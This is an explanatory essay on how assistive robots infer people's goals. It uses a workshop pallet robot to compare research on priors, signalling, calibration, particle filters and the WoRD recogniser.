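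An agent has to make this inference earlier to protect someone than to assist them. A helper can wait until David starts searching for his mug, but the pallet robot has to choose a place before the woodturner discovers the mistake.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Someone new to the workshop may know where both machines are but not which one they enjoy. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help such a person. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines, and the chooser learns about an option only by trying it. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one they get, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

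Most methods for learning preferences assume that the person already knows what they like and occasionally makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues simulated five kinds of learner and estimated the value of each option from each learner's first five choices. For three of the five kinds, a robot making this assumption ended up with a worse estimate than its starting guess.

They then measured how much the robot's help changed the total reward over 50 choices among four options, each giving 0 or 1 when chosen.

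| How the person learns | Robot models the learning correctly | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
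| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help based on the wrong assumption was worse than no help in four of the five cases. The person who follows a near-optimal strategy can gain little from any robot. Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in the first column to imperfect training.

They also prove that a mistake of this kind can be permanent. Suppose a person knows how good one option is, tries another, has bad luck and goes back to the first. A robot that always provides the person's most frequent choice will keep giving them the first option, so they never discover that the second is better. In the workshop, a newcomer might spend a few visits at the kiln because it was the first machine they saw. If the robot then leaves pallets in front of the lathe, they may never learn that they prefer turning wood.

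Chan and colleagues also let the robot choose each time between picking an option itself and letting the person pick. The policy that worked best had three stages. The robot first had the person try every option, then watched what they chose, and finally provided their apparent favourite. The person's early choices became useful evidence once they had tried the options. These results come from simulated learners, and a robot that modelled the wrong kind of learning often did harm too.

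How much an early choice reveals depends on how the person learns. If someone repeats every success and abandons every failure, each choice shows whether the last one pleased them. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, describe the opposite extreme, a person who tries things at random for a while and then settles on the best. The random choices show nothing about how good any option is. The later choices show which option the person thinks is best, but not how much better they think it is than the others.

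The moment when a person gives something up can reveal more. Guo and colleagues consider a learner who tries two options in turn and keeps an average and a margin of error for each. The margins shrink with every try, and the learner drops the worse option once the difference between the averages exceeds the two margins combined. An observer who knows this rule can work backwards:

difference in value ≈ 2 × √(2 × ln T ÷ n)

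Here T is the total number of choices the learner will make, n is the number of times they tried the option before dropping it, and values run from 0 to 1. If T is 1,000, the difference is about 0.53 when the learner drops an option after 200 tries and about 0.37 when they drop it after 400, because options closer in value take more tries to tell apart.

Guo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tries, so halving it takes about four times as many, and that no method can do much better. They also assume that the observer knows how the person learns. A robot won't see anybody try a lathe 200 times before deciding against it, so in a workshop the useful part of the result is that a handful of visits isn't enough to tell how much somebody would miss an option.

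### "Undecided" as a candidate goal

A person who is looking or trying has an interest in keeping several options open. Whether the pallet robot can represent that interest depends on its list of candidate goals. The table gives the total cost of each place for four kinds of person.

| What the person will do | Kiln door | Lathe door | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the kiln | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Use the lathe | 0 | 11 | 4 |
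| Look first, then use one or the other with equal chances | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Try both | 10 | 11 | 4 |

If the list contains only the kiln and the lathe, the expected costs of the two doors always add up to 11, whatever p is. For somebody who wants to try both machines, they add up to 21, so no value of p can represent this person. A p of 0.5 does represent somebody who is only looking, but the robot won't arrive at 0.5 if it treats their walk past X as evidence for the kiln.

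The remedy is to add "undecided" to the list of goals. The rules of Alamdari and colleagues allow this, because each entry needs only a probability and a score for each state the robot might leave behind. Suppose a quarter of visitors want to try both machines, starting with either, and the rest are evenly split between the kiln and the lathe. After the person passes X, the lathe door has an expected cost of 4.4, so the robot goes to the yard. If that quarter are only looking, and all look at the kiln first, the expected cost is 3.6 and the robot still uses the lathe door. The robot switches to the yard when about 21% of visitors want to try both, or when about 34% are only looking.

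A robot that allows for undecided people might never block anything, because "undecided" could explain any behaviour. Under the worst-case rule, the robot never blocks anything, even after it has ruled out the lathe as a goal. Under the expected-value rule, whether it does depends on the prior. In the example, the probability that the person wants to try both stays at a quarter however long the robot watches them walk to the kiln, because somebody who tries the kiln first walks there just like somebody who wants only the kiln.

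*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* suggests that a person who pauses for a long time to think before a decisive step may still be choosing. But they may be choosing between two routes to the same goal, in which case the robot should keep both routes clear and need not protect a second machine.

Neither the food-truck model nor the assistive bandit includes "undecided" as a separate goal, so these experiments don't show how well the remedy would work with real people. The robot would also need a sensible prior, which it could estimate by counting how many earlier visitors used both machines on days when neither was blocked.

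## Deciding when early behaviour is enough to narrow protection

A person who has decided to use the kiln and knows the way there may still not reveal that goal at first. If the same corridor leads to both the kiln and the lathe, people going to either machine walk down it. A robot that puts the pallet down while the person's goal is still ambiguous is relying on its prior about which machine they want. Whether that is wise depends on how accurate the prior is and how soon the person's movements will indicate their goal.

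### How long the opening can last

*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced *worst-case distinctiveness*, the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins an optimal plan for at least two of the candidate goals. Once an observer has seen more actions than that, at most one goal still fits, provided that the person follows an optimal plan, actions have predictable results and the observer misses nothing.

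Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. Passengers can't move diagonally, and the nearest gate is six steps away. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before the shortest route requires a turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. This measure describes only the slowest case, since a passenger who turns left on entering reveals the goal immediately.

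To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues use a planner to control two imaginary people who start together and have different goals. The planner counts each step they take together as slightly shorter than a normal step, but the difference is too small to make a longer route worthwhile. It therefore keeps them together for as long as their shortest routes allow, and the number of steps before they part is the value for that pair of goals. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair.

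The measure can also guide changes to the building. One barrier, placed so that passengers must turn left or right as they enter, cuts the measure from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. A considerate robot should be wary of using its pallet as such a barrier. Keren and colleagues preserve the length of the best route to each listed goal, but that doesn't help a person who wants something else or can't use the remaining route.

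People who don't take the shortest route can hide their goals for longer. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015) gave each person a budget of extra steps and counted every route within that budget as possible. They prove that a larger budget never shortens the opening. In a slightly different version of the hall, the barrier helps only if the budget is less than two steps. They also tried removing up to four actions from test problems with a budget of four steps. Within an hour of computing, this shortened the opening in 42% of the grid problems and 35% of the block problems.

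A budget describes human error only crudely. Wayllace and Yeoh, in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, also set a limit, on the number of suboptimal actions, and allow for actions with uncertain results. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, object that people stray from the best plan in systematic ways. They therefore start from a model of the person, such as one who overvalues immediate rewards or a neural network trained on human behaviour. They then work out the path this person would take to each goal and count the actions that all the paths share at the start. Their experiments with human participants confirmed that environments redesigned this way make goals easier to infer.

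A person's habits can therefore lengthen or shorten the opening. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who always walks to the grocery store through the park. That person reveals the goal as soon as they leave home.

How long behaviour stays ambiguous also varies a great deal between settings, so a rule such as "decide after the first third of the plan" would be unreliable. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) tests two recognisers on a benchmark with ten kinds of goal and plans of about ten actions. Both reached 100% accuracy after 30% of the plan, because most plans there diverge after a few actions. A passenger in the airport hall, however, can cover two thirds of the distance without revealing their goal.

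### What the prior decides

If everyone behaves the same way whatever their goal, the likelihoods are equal and the posterior equals the prior. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about a goal, on average, from watching. In a shared corridor, that amount is zero bits. The paper also treats the prior as belonging to the observer. If the pallet robot blocks the lathe while a visitor is still in the corridor, it can base that decision only on what it knows about other visits.

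Such knowledge can be useful. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, estimated priors from earlier episodes. Their method runs a recogniser on each episode, checks the result against the true goal and, if it was right, adds one to that goal's count. The prior is then:

prior = (k + count for this goal) ÷ (k × number of goals + total count)

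Here k is the number of imaginary episodes per goal, which keeps every prior above zero. The table shows the percentage of block-stacking problems in which the recogniser ranked the true goal first among about 20 candidates, alone or tied.

| Actions seen | Equal priors | Learned prior, person always wants the same goal | Learned prior, person wants a favourite half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 67.9 | 43.9 |
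| 50% | 59.0 | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.6 |

The learned priors helped most when the recogniser had seen 30% of the actions, or about three. Accuracy then rose from 39.3% with equal priors to 96.5% for the person with one goal and 83.6% for the person with a favourite. With every action visible, the recogniser was perfect with equal priors, but with the learned prior it was wrong in a third of the problems where the person's goals varied. This is probably because the recogniser with equal priors named 1.5 goals on average, and a tie counted as a success. The learned prior broke the ties, presumably often by choosing the favourite. A tie was the better result for the pallet robot, because it goes to the yard when it can't tell whether the goal is the kiln or the lathe.

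The prior also depends on k, which Gusmão and colleagues set to 1. With two goals, two kiln visitors in a row would then give the kiln a prior of 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. That is above the threshold of 0.7, so the robot would block the lathe before the third visitor had taken a step. With k at 5, the prior would pass the threshold only after seven kiln visitors in a row.

Another weakness is that their method counts an episode only when the recogniser was right. Goals that are hard to recognise therefore get priors that are too low, which makes the recogniser miss them more often.

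### A ceiling on what one step can show

A step can fit the best plans for two goals and still be better evidence for one of them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a limit on how much better that evidence can be. Suppose a visitor to a workshop with a different layout comes to a fork where only the left turn is on a shortest route to the lathe, but both turns are on shortest routes to the kiln. Going left fits both goals but is better evidence that the visitor is heading for the lathe.

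A perfectly efficient person who wants the lathe always goes left, so the likelihood is 1. One who wants the kiln has no reason to prefer either side and goes left half the time, so the likelihood is ½. If b is the prior probability of the lathe, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior for the lathe = b ÷ (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

This is a ceiling because assuming a different degree of rationality can't raise it. If people sometimes make mistakes, the step's likelihood falls below 1 when the goal is the lathe, but stays at ½ when the goal is the kiln, because the two routes to the kiln are equally good. In general, if the step is one of k best steps for the lathe and one of m best steps for the kiln, the ceiling is mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)). When k and m are equal, the step leaves the prior unchanged.

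The pallet robot blocks the lathe when the lathe's probability is below 0.3, blocks the kiln when the lathe's probability is above 0.6, and otherwise goes to the yard.

| Prior for the lathe | Where the pallet goes before the step | Highest posterior after a left turn | Where the pallet goes after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lathe door | 0.18 | Lathe door |
| 0.15 | Lathe door | 0.26 | Lathe door |
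| 0.20 | Lathe door | 0.33 | Yard |
| 0.35 | Yard | 0.52 | Yard |
| 0.50 | Yard | 0.67 | Kiln door |

Solving 2b ÷ (1 + b) = 0.3 gives a b of about 0.18. A woodturner whose goal had a prior below 0.18 will find the lathe blocked even after taking the best possible step towards it. Turning right wouldn't help, because only someone who wants the kiln would turn right.

Observing more steps can get past the ceiling. Each fork of the same kind doubles the odds in favour of the lathe, so a prior of 0.10 rises to 0.18 after one fork and 0.31 after two, just enough to send the pallet to the yard. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game, the robot has to place the last block straight after the person's move, so there is no second fork.

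### Reading steps as signals

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. In its example, a person wants soup while the kitchen robot believes the goal is salad. The person pauses. A robot that expects signals infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach at that point, and it switches to soup. In a simulated game with four recipes and a person with a rationality parameter of 5, the team cooked the right recipe 97% of the time when both sides reasoned this way and 46% of the time when neither did. With a parameter of 1, the rates were 29% and 24%.

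Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach a similar result with less computation, by reasoning through a short chain:

1. An ordinary person picks any efficient move.
2. A simple robot assumes that everyone is ordinary. It usually, though not always, makes the move that looks best.
3. A person who knows about the simple robot picks the move that gets the most useful response from it.
4. The actual robot assumes that it is dealing with the person in step 3.

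In the block game, someone who wants the second shape could place the next block on the side or on top. Only a block on top makes the simple robot certain of the second shape, so placing it there gets the person slightly better help. The person in step 3 would therefore choose the top. The actual robot concludes that anyone who chooses the side must want the first shape, however unlikely it had thought that shape was.

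The result holds under three conditions. Each move must be the best signal for at most one goal. Signalling must not make the person's plan less efficient, and here it doesn't, because both moves belong to an efficient plan for the second shape. The person must also be almost perfectly rational, because the better signal may be only slightly better. The table uses the paper's formulas, with one point for each correct block, minus one for each wrong block, and a rationality parameter of 1 for the simple robot. The last column assumes that the person's parameter is 2, near the top of the range that the earlier experiments fitted to human judgements.

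| Prior for the first shape | Points gained by signalling the second shape clearly | Highest posterior for the first shape after a side move, ordinary reading | Posterior after the same move, signalling reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The signalling reading fixes the outcome for the person at a prior of 0.30, where the robot was already nearly right. At priors of 0.10 and below, it does no better than the ordinary reading unless the person behaves far more consistently than people seem to.

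A bystander creates a different problem, because they may not be signalling. If the robot assumes that a visitor at the workshop fork is signalling, it takes a left turn as proof that they want the lathe, although half the people who want the kiln also turn left. The next table gives the expected total cost when the lathe has a prior probability of 0.10 and the robot places the pallet after seeing the turn.

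| How the robot reads the turn | Visitor is just walking | Visitor is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| As ordinary behaviour | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| As a signal | 4.95 | 0.9 |

Reading turns as signals pays off only if at least 73% of visitors are signalling.

The results follow the order that Milli and Dragan prove for any game in which a robot and a person share the same payoff. With a person who sends signals, a robot that expects them does at least as well as an ordinary robot. The ordinary robot does at least as well with that person as with someone who doesn't signal, because a person who signals has chosen moves that improve on ordinary behaviour. With a person who doesn't signal, the ordinary robot does at least as well as the robot that expects signals, because the ordinary robot is the best response to such a person. So no pairing does worse than a robot that expects signals and a person who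 doesn't send them.

Their data suggest that 73% is a high threshold. Sixty people moved through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them two points. Some of them knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The teaching model fit only 70.0% of these people better than the ordinary model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, accuracy dropped to 90% for the robot that expected teaching and hardly changed for the ordinary robot.

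The mixture doesn't explain everything, because the robot that expected teaching would still have been ahead at 90%, but it was slightly behind with the real participants. Giving it a model that allowed for a mixture of ordinary and teaching behaviour didn't help either, even though that model predicted people's moves much better. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model can be better at predicting what people do and worse at inferring why they do it.

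Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the signalling reading makes a robot more responsive to people, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This helps someone who is working with the robot and wants to correct it. But a passer-by who turns for no particular reason can cause the robot to move a pallet in front of the kiln.

Deliberate signals can quickly overcome a bad prior. Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-Blimp*, built a small airship that people direct by pushing it or saying things like "go left". In simulations with eight goals, the airship needed an average of 1.75 cues to settle on the right one when it started with equal priors, and 1.88 when it started with 40% of its belief on the goal furthest from the right one. But a single cue can mislead. One user pushed the airship towards the wrong goal to get it around an obstacle that only the user knew about,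 and then said "go right". The person and the robot must also share a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person could press a blue button to ask for a red object, which would work as long as the robot expected it.

### Waiting, looking or acting reversibly

A robot that can't yet tell what a bystander wants could wait. The value of waiting is the expected cost of the best choice now minus the expected cost of choosing once the goal is clear. If the robot knew the person wanted the kiln, it would use the lathe door at a cost of 1. If it knew they wanted the lathe, it would use the kiln door at no cost. If p is the probability that the person wants the kiln, the expected cost with the goal known is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), which is p.

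| p (kiln) | Best place now | Expected cost now | Expected cost once the goal is clear | Most that waiting is worth, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Kiln door | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 0.30 | Kiln door | 3.0 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | Yard | 4.0 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| 0.70 | Yard or lathe door | 4.0 | 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 0.88 | Lathe door | 2.2 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | Lathe door | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Suppose each moment of delay is as bad for the robot as an extra step. At a p of 0.5, it should wait if the ambiguous opening of the person's route will last three more steps, and go to the yard now if it will last four. Worst-case distinctiveness gives an upper limit on the length of that opening for people who walk efficiently. The limit is too low for someone who dawdles, so a robot that plans to wait also needs a deadline for going to the yard.

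These values assume that the next observation reveals the visitor's goal, but the turn at the fork in the previous examples often doesn't. With equal priors, the visitor turns right a quarter of the time, which proves that they want the kiln. Otherwise they turn left, which raises the probability of the lathe to 0.67. The expected loss after seeing the turn is 2.75 steps, so waiting for it is worth 1.25 steps, not 3.5. With a prior of 0.10 for the lathe, waiting is worth nothing, because the pallet goes to the lathe door whichever way the visitor turns.

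A robot can also act to find out more, which researchers call *active goal recognition*. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) study an observer that has its own work to do. In one test, a person walks along a corridor to one of 21 doors, which only the observer can open. At each moment the observer can work and gain 10 points, look at the person and lose 2, or open a door. It gains 100 points for opening the right door when the person is there and loses 100 for a mistake. In the other test, the observer has to walk to where it can see a person moving between four workstations, then help at the last one.

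| Observer | Average points, corridor | Average points, workstations |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the person, free of charge | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Chooses when to look | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Ignores the person | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Ignores its own work | 68.1 | 53.3 |

In the corridor, the observer's best strategy was to work for the first few steps, because looking that early revealed little. The observer then looked once, opened the door if the person was standing at it, and otherwise went back to work before checking again. However, the observer knew exactly how the person would move, and the software could not solve versions with more than about 6,000 states.

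The pallet robot could apply the same reasoning. If it could resolve its uncertainty by taking two steps to a corner and seeing whether the visitor is carrying clay, its expected total cost at a p of 0.5 would be 2.5, compared with 4 for the yard. At a p of 0.95, the walk would add more to the expected cost than the information would save.

The robot can also choose an action it can undo. Suppose it leaves the pallet at the kiln door, which takes no extra steps, and keeps watching. If the visitor heads for the kiln, the robot moves the pallet to the lathe door in three steps. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 1.5 if the robot always moves the pallet in time. If the robot is too late in a fraction f of the cases when the visitor wants the kiln, and the visitor then loses the full 10, the expected loss is 1.5 + 3.5f. This is still better than using the yard as long as f is below about 0.7.

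| Response at p = 0.5 | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Go to the yard now | 4 |
| Wait d steps until the goal is clear | 0.5 + d |
| Walk two steps to look | 2.5 |
| Use the kiln door and move the pallet if necessary | 1.5 + 3.5f |

Putting the pallet down early is reversible, but it can produce false evidence, as using up the milk did in the kitchen. Somebody who wanted the kiln may see the pallet from the corridor and turn towards the lathe. While the robot waits or looks from a distance, both doors stay clear and the person's route still shows what they want. If the robot does put the pallet down early and a visitor slows down or turns back on seeing it, the robot should treat that as evidence that they wanted the kiln.

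## Checking whether the belief is too certain

Waiting, looking and choosing the yard all depend on the robot noticing that it is unsure. If its recogniser assigns 0.95 to the kiln whenever the evidence slightly favours it, the robot goes straight to the lathe door and never considers waiting. Such a recogniser may identify the right goal as often as any other but have poor *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often they prove right. When a well-calibrated recogniser gives the kiln 0.7, the person wants the kiln about 70% of the time.

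A single posterior is rarely enough to tell whether a recogniser is too certain. An exception is a posterior higher than the evidence allows. With equal priors, one left turn at the fork can't raise an ordinary walker's probability of wanting the lathe above 0.67, so a recogniser that reports 0.9 must have a fault. Usually somebody has to find the cause of the excess certainty or compare the recogniser's reports with what people went on to do.

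### A rationality parameter set too high

The higher the β a recogniser assumes, the less likely it thinks mistakes are. Someone who wants the lathe has to go two steps out of their way to pass point X. The probability that they do so is 0.35 if β is 0.3, 0.12 if β is 1 and 0.002 if β is 3. A recogniser that assumes a β of 3 treats passing X as near proof that the person wants the kiln. A woodturner who passes X because they weren't paying attention then finds the lathe blocked.

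Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that this happens in general. They study robots that infer what somebody values from demonstrations, from choices between two options, and from when the person stops the robot. As the assumed β rises, the robot's belief concentrates on fewer explanations. The likelihood of the person's true preferences falls exponentially if they have made a mistake, but if they have made none, those preferences are among the best explanations at any β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who can't estimate β well to guess low.

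They also show that a designer can estimate β by giving people a known goal, watching how they pursue it, and picking the β that best fits what they do. In simulations, 20 such responses were enough for the robot to do about as well as one that knew the true value. A robot that assumed a β of 1 did much worse when people made many mistakes. In the workshop, a designer could watch 100 people on their way to the lathe. If 35 of them pass X, β is about 0.3, and if 12 do, it is about 1.

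The advice to guess low doesn't transfer directly to the pallet robot. Ghosal and colleagues judge a robot by how well its behaviour suits the person, and their robot isn't penalised for caution. The pallet robot has to walk four steps to the yard, and with a caring coefficient of 1, assuming 0.3 when the true value is 1 wastes more than the opposite mistake.

### The same evidence counted twice

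Suppose the designer has correctly measured β as 0.3. The person passes X, p is 0.65, and the robot goes to the yard. But two cameras cover that corner, and the software treats their reports as separate observations. It therefore counts the same two-step detour twice, which raises p to 0.77.

| Times the software counts the detour | p (kiln) | Where the pallet goes | Expected cost by the robot's own estimate | True expected cost |
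|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | Yard | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.77 | Lathe door | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.86 | Lathe door | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.95 | Lathe door | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The person has done nothing new, but the robot now blocks the lathe and expects this to save effort. The worst-case rule avoids this error because the lathe's probability stays above zero however many times the software counts the same evidence. The rule fails only if that probability becomes exactly zero. The robot then scores the kiln door at 10, the yard at 4 and the lathe door at 1, and blocks the lathe under this rule too.

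This mistake can also come from how a recogniser updates its belief. Ramírez and Geffner's formula scores the whole route so far, so a recogniser that runs it after each sighting has to start from the original prior every time. If it starts from its latest posterior, it counts the earlier steps again with every update.

Robots that share information can also become too certain. In *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping*, Tchuiev and Indelman (2020) consider a team in which one robot passes its findings to a second, which passes them on to a third along with its own. If the third robot has also heard from the first, it may count the same measurement twice and become overconfident about what kind of object it is looking at. In their method, each robot stores what it has received from every other robot separately and removes the old information before adding the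 new.

Different pieces of evidence can overlap. A person who has taken one wrong turn because they think the lathe is still beside the kiln will take the next wrong turn for the same reason. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) describes the effect in a system for diagnosing lymph-node disease. The system combined findings as if they were independent, although some subtle links between them remained, and its probabilities were "overly peaked". In 5 of 24 cases, evaluators preferred another method that also overcounted the evidence. A second flaw in that method seems to have partly cancelled the overcounting.

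One remedy is to estimate how strongly the observations depend on each other. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) does this for research on historical cases, where several pieces of evidence may come from one interview. It assigns a correlation to each pair of observations, where 0 means independent, and recalculates the strength of the evidence. Survey researchers use a rougher rule: n observations with a correlation of c count as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c) independent ones. By that rule, the robot should still go to the yard if the correlation between its two sightings is above about 0.42. Sightings from two cameras aimed at the same corner have a correlation close to 1.

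### Classifiers that learn from one answer per path

Some recognisers have no β because they don't model behaviour explicitly. A *classifier* is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the path so far and returns a probability for each goal. It learns from recorded paths, each labelled with the goal the person reached. Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the labelled goal.

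Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, blame this loss for overconfidence. Each path has a single label, so the loss is lowest when the network puts all its probability on that label, even if the path so far fits several goals.

That explanation is incomplete. Suppose 100 people walk down the same corridor and 60 of them go on to the kiln. A network that gives every walker the same probability of going there has an average loss of 0.67 if that probability is 0.6 and 1.23 if it is 0.95, so training should favour 0.6. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this makes the overconfidence of trained networks look paradoxical. A likely reason is that a large network can memorise the exact curve of each recorded walk and match it to that person's goal, which brings the loss close to zero. A new visitor's curve carries no such information, but the network's predictions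 are just as confident. Mattei and Loureiro add that, in theoretical work on large models, calibration doesn't simply get worse as the model grows.

### Goals that a particle filter loses

Recognisers such as Sequential Inverse Plan Search hold their belief as a limited set of particles. Resampling is random, so it can remove a goal that still has a modest probability.

Suppose a filter starts with 20 particles split evenly between the kiln and the lathe, is reweighted after the person passes X, and is resampled once. The probability that no lathe particle survives depends heavily on β.

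| β | Probability of the lathe | Chance that resampling deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 95% |

Overconfidence and lost particles therefore make each other worse. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which an overconfident observation model makes resampling repeatedly clone the same few particles, and the whole set may end up far from the truth. The lathe's probability can then be exactly zero, so even the worst-case rule doesn't protect it.

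The usual repair is to draw a fixed share of the particles from outside the current set, for instance at random from all the possibilities. *Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) calls this reinvigoration. Similarly, the filter in Wang, Guralnik and Dixon's *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (2025) keeps the best particles, copies them in proportion to their weight, and restarts the rest at random places. The restarted particles get the same weight as the others, regardless of the earlier evidence.

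If one particle in 20 restarts at the lathe, the lathe's probability goes back up to 0.05, which is enough for the worst-case rule to protect it again. The restart doesn't change the choice under the expected-value rule, because p is still 0.95. Unlike this restart, the rejuvenation step in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* has an acceptance test that stops a revived goal from getting more probability than the evidence supports.

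Reporting only the heaviest particle also misleads. Wang and colleagues give the example of three particles at different places with nearly equal weights. The heaviest has slightly more than a third of the total weight, so it is wrong almost two times in three. Averaging the three locations is no better, since the average may be a spot that matches none of them, such as the empty floor between the kiln and the lathe.

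### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a set of visits in which the person's real goal is known. The commonest measure is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts the recogniser's answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with how often the answers were right:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |share right − average confidence|

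Suppose a recogniser gives its leading goal a probability of 0.55 for 60 of 100 visitors and is correct for 33 of them. For the other 40, it gives the leading goal 0.95 and is correct for 28. The calibration error is zero in the first group and 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 in the second, so the weighted average is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. This average understates the error that matters for the pallet robot, which goes to the yard for everyone in the first group and blocks doors only for visitors in the second. In the second group, the stated risk of a mistake is 5%, but the actual risk is 30%.

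The *Brier score* is calculated for each answer separately, without sorting answers into groups. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the real goal and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 for complete certainty about the real goal to 2 for complete certainty about a wrong one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) uses both measures, partly because sorting answers into groups tends to hide some of the error.

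Good calibration isn't enough either. A recogniser that gives both machines 0.5 whatever the person does has zero calibration error if half of all visitors want each machine, but the robot would go to the yard every time.

### WoRD and the cost of early certainty

Anschel and Keren's method, called WoRD, tries to stay uncertain for as long as the path is ambiguous. It learns how people move towards each goal from recorded paths. For each candidate goal, it keeps a guess at the person's whole path, and at each new sighting it takes four steps:

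1. It adds some random noise to the guess.
2. A neural network removes the noise little by little, which turns the guess back into a plausible path to that goal. At each step, the method also pulls the path towards the positions where it has seen the person.
3. It repeats this for a set of sample paths and scores how well they fit the sightings. Bayes' rule then turns the scores into a probability for each goal.
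4. It stores the path as the starting point for the next sighting.

*Diffusion* generates data by removing noise, and many image generators work this way. Each goal has its own path, so two goals can stay equally likely as long as plausible paths to both fit the sightings. Each update takes about 7 to 12 milliseconds, compared with one or two for an ordinary filter.

Anschel and Keren tested WoRD in three simulated settings and two real ones. The simulations had three or four goals, and one of them had obstacles that kept the path ambiguous for longer. The real data were recordings of vehicles at three German roundabouts and pedestrians at four German intersections. The test location was never among those used for training. The five competitors were:

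- a rule based on distance and direction of movement;
- a set of Kalman filters, which track one expected path per goal;
- a particle filter;
- a classifier trained with cross-entropy;
- the Reverse Diffuser, which uses WoRD's network but takes the sightings into account only after it has generated the paths.

The table shows how they compare at the roundabouts on four measures. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of moments at which the highest-ranked goal is the real one. The Brier score is defined above. The third measure is the average probability given to the real goal in the worst tenth of moments. The *confident-and-wrong rate* is the share of moments at which a wrong goal has a probability of at least 0.92.

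| Recogniser | Top-1 accuracy | Brier score | Real goal's probability, worst tenth | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and direction | 32.8% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 44.6% |
| Kalman filters | 53.1% | 0.42 | 0.06 | 29.8% |
| Particle filter | 62.7% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 24.7% |
| Classifier | 63.4% | 0.32 | 0.05 | 48.4% |
| Reverse Diffuser | 64.9% | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22.4% |
| WoRD | 71.3% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 14.1% |

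Every vehicle follows the same arc until it turns off, so for most of the way a good recogniser should spread its probability over the remaining exits. The classifier has about the same top-1 accuracy as the particle filter, but it makes confident wrong predictions twice as often.

High accuracy can hide overconfidence. In the easiest simulation, which had three goals and paths that soon diverged, the classifier was more accurate than WoRD (88.4% against 84.6%) but was confidently wrong more than five times as often (24.7% against 4.6%).

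Some of these figures can't be right as the paper defines them. Whenever the classifier gives a wrong goal a probability of at least 0.92, its highest-ranked goal is wrong. At the roundabouts its highest-ranked goal was wrong at only 36.6% of moments, so it can't have been confident and wrong at 48.4%. The easy simulation has the same problem, with a wrong highest-ranked goal at 11.6% of moments and a confident-and-wrong rate of 24.7%. WoRD's results also conflict. If it gave a wrong exit at least 0.92 at 14.1% of moments, the real exit had at most 0.08 at those moments. The average over the worst tenth then can't be 0.34. Anschel and Keren may have computed some measures over different stretches of the paths. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the gaps between them. WoRD came first on all four measures in both real settings, and the classifier had the highest confident-and-wrong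 rate in both.

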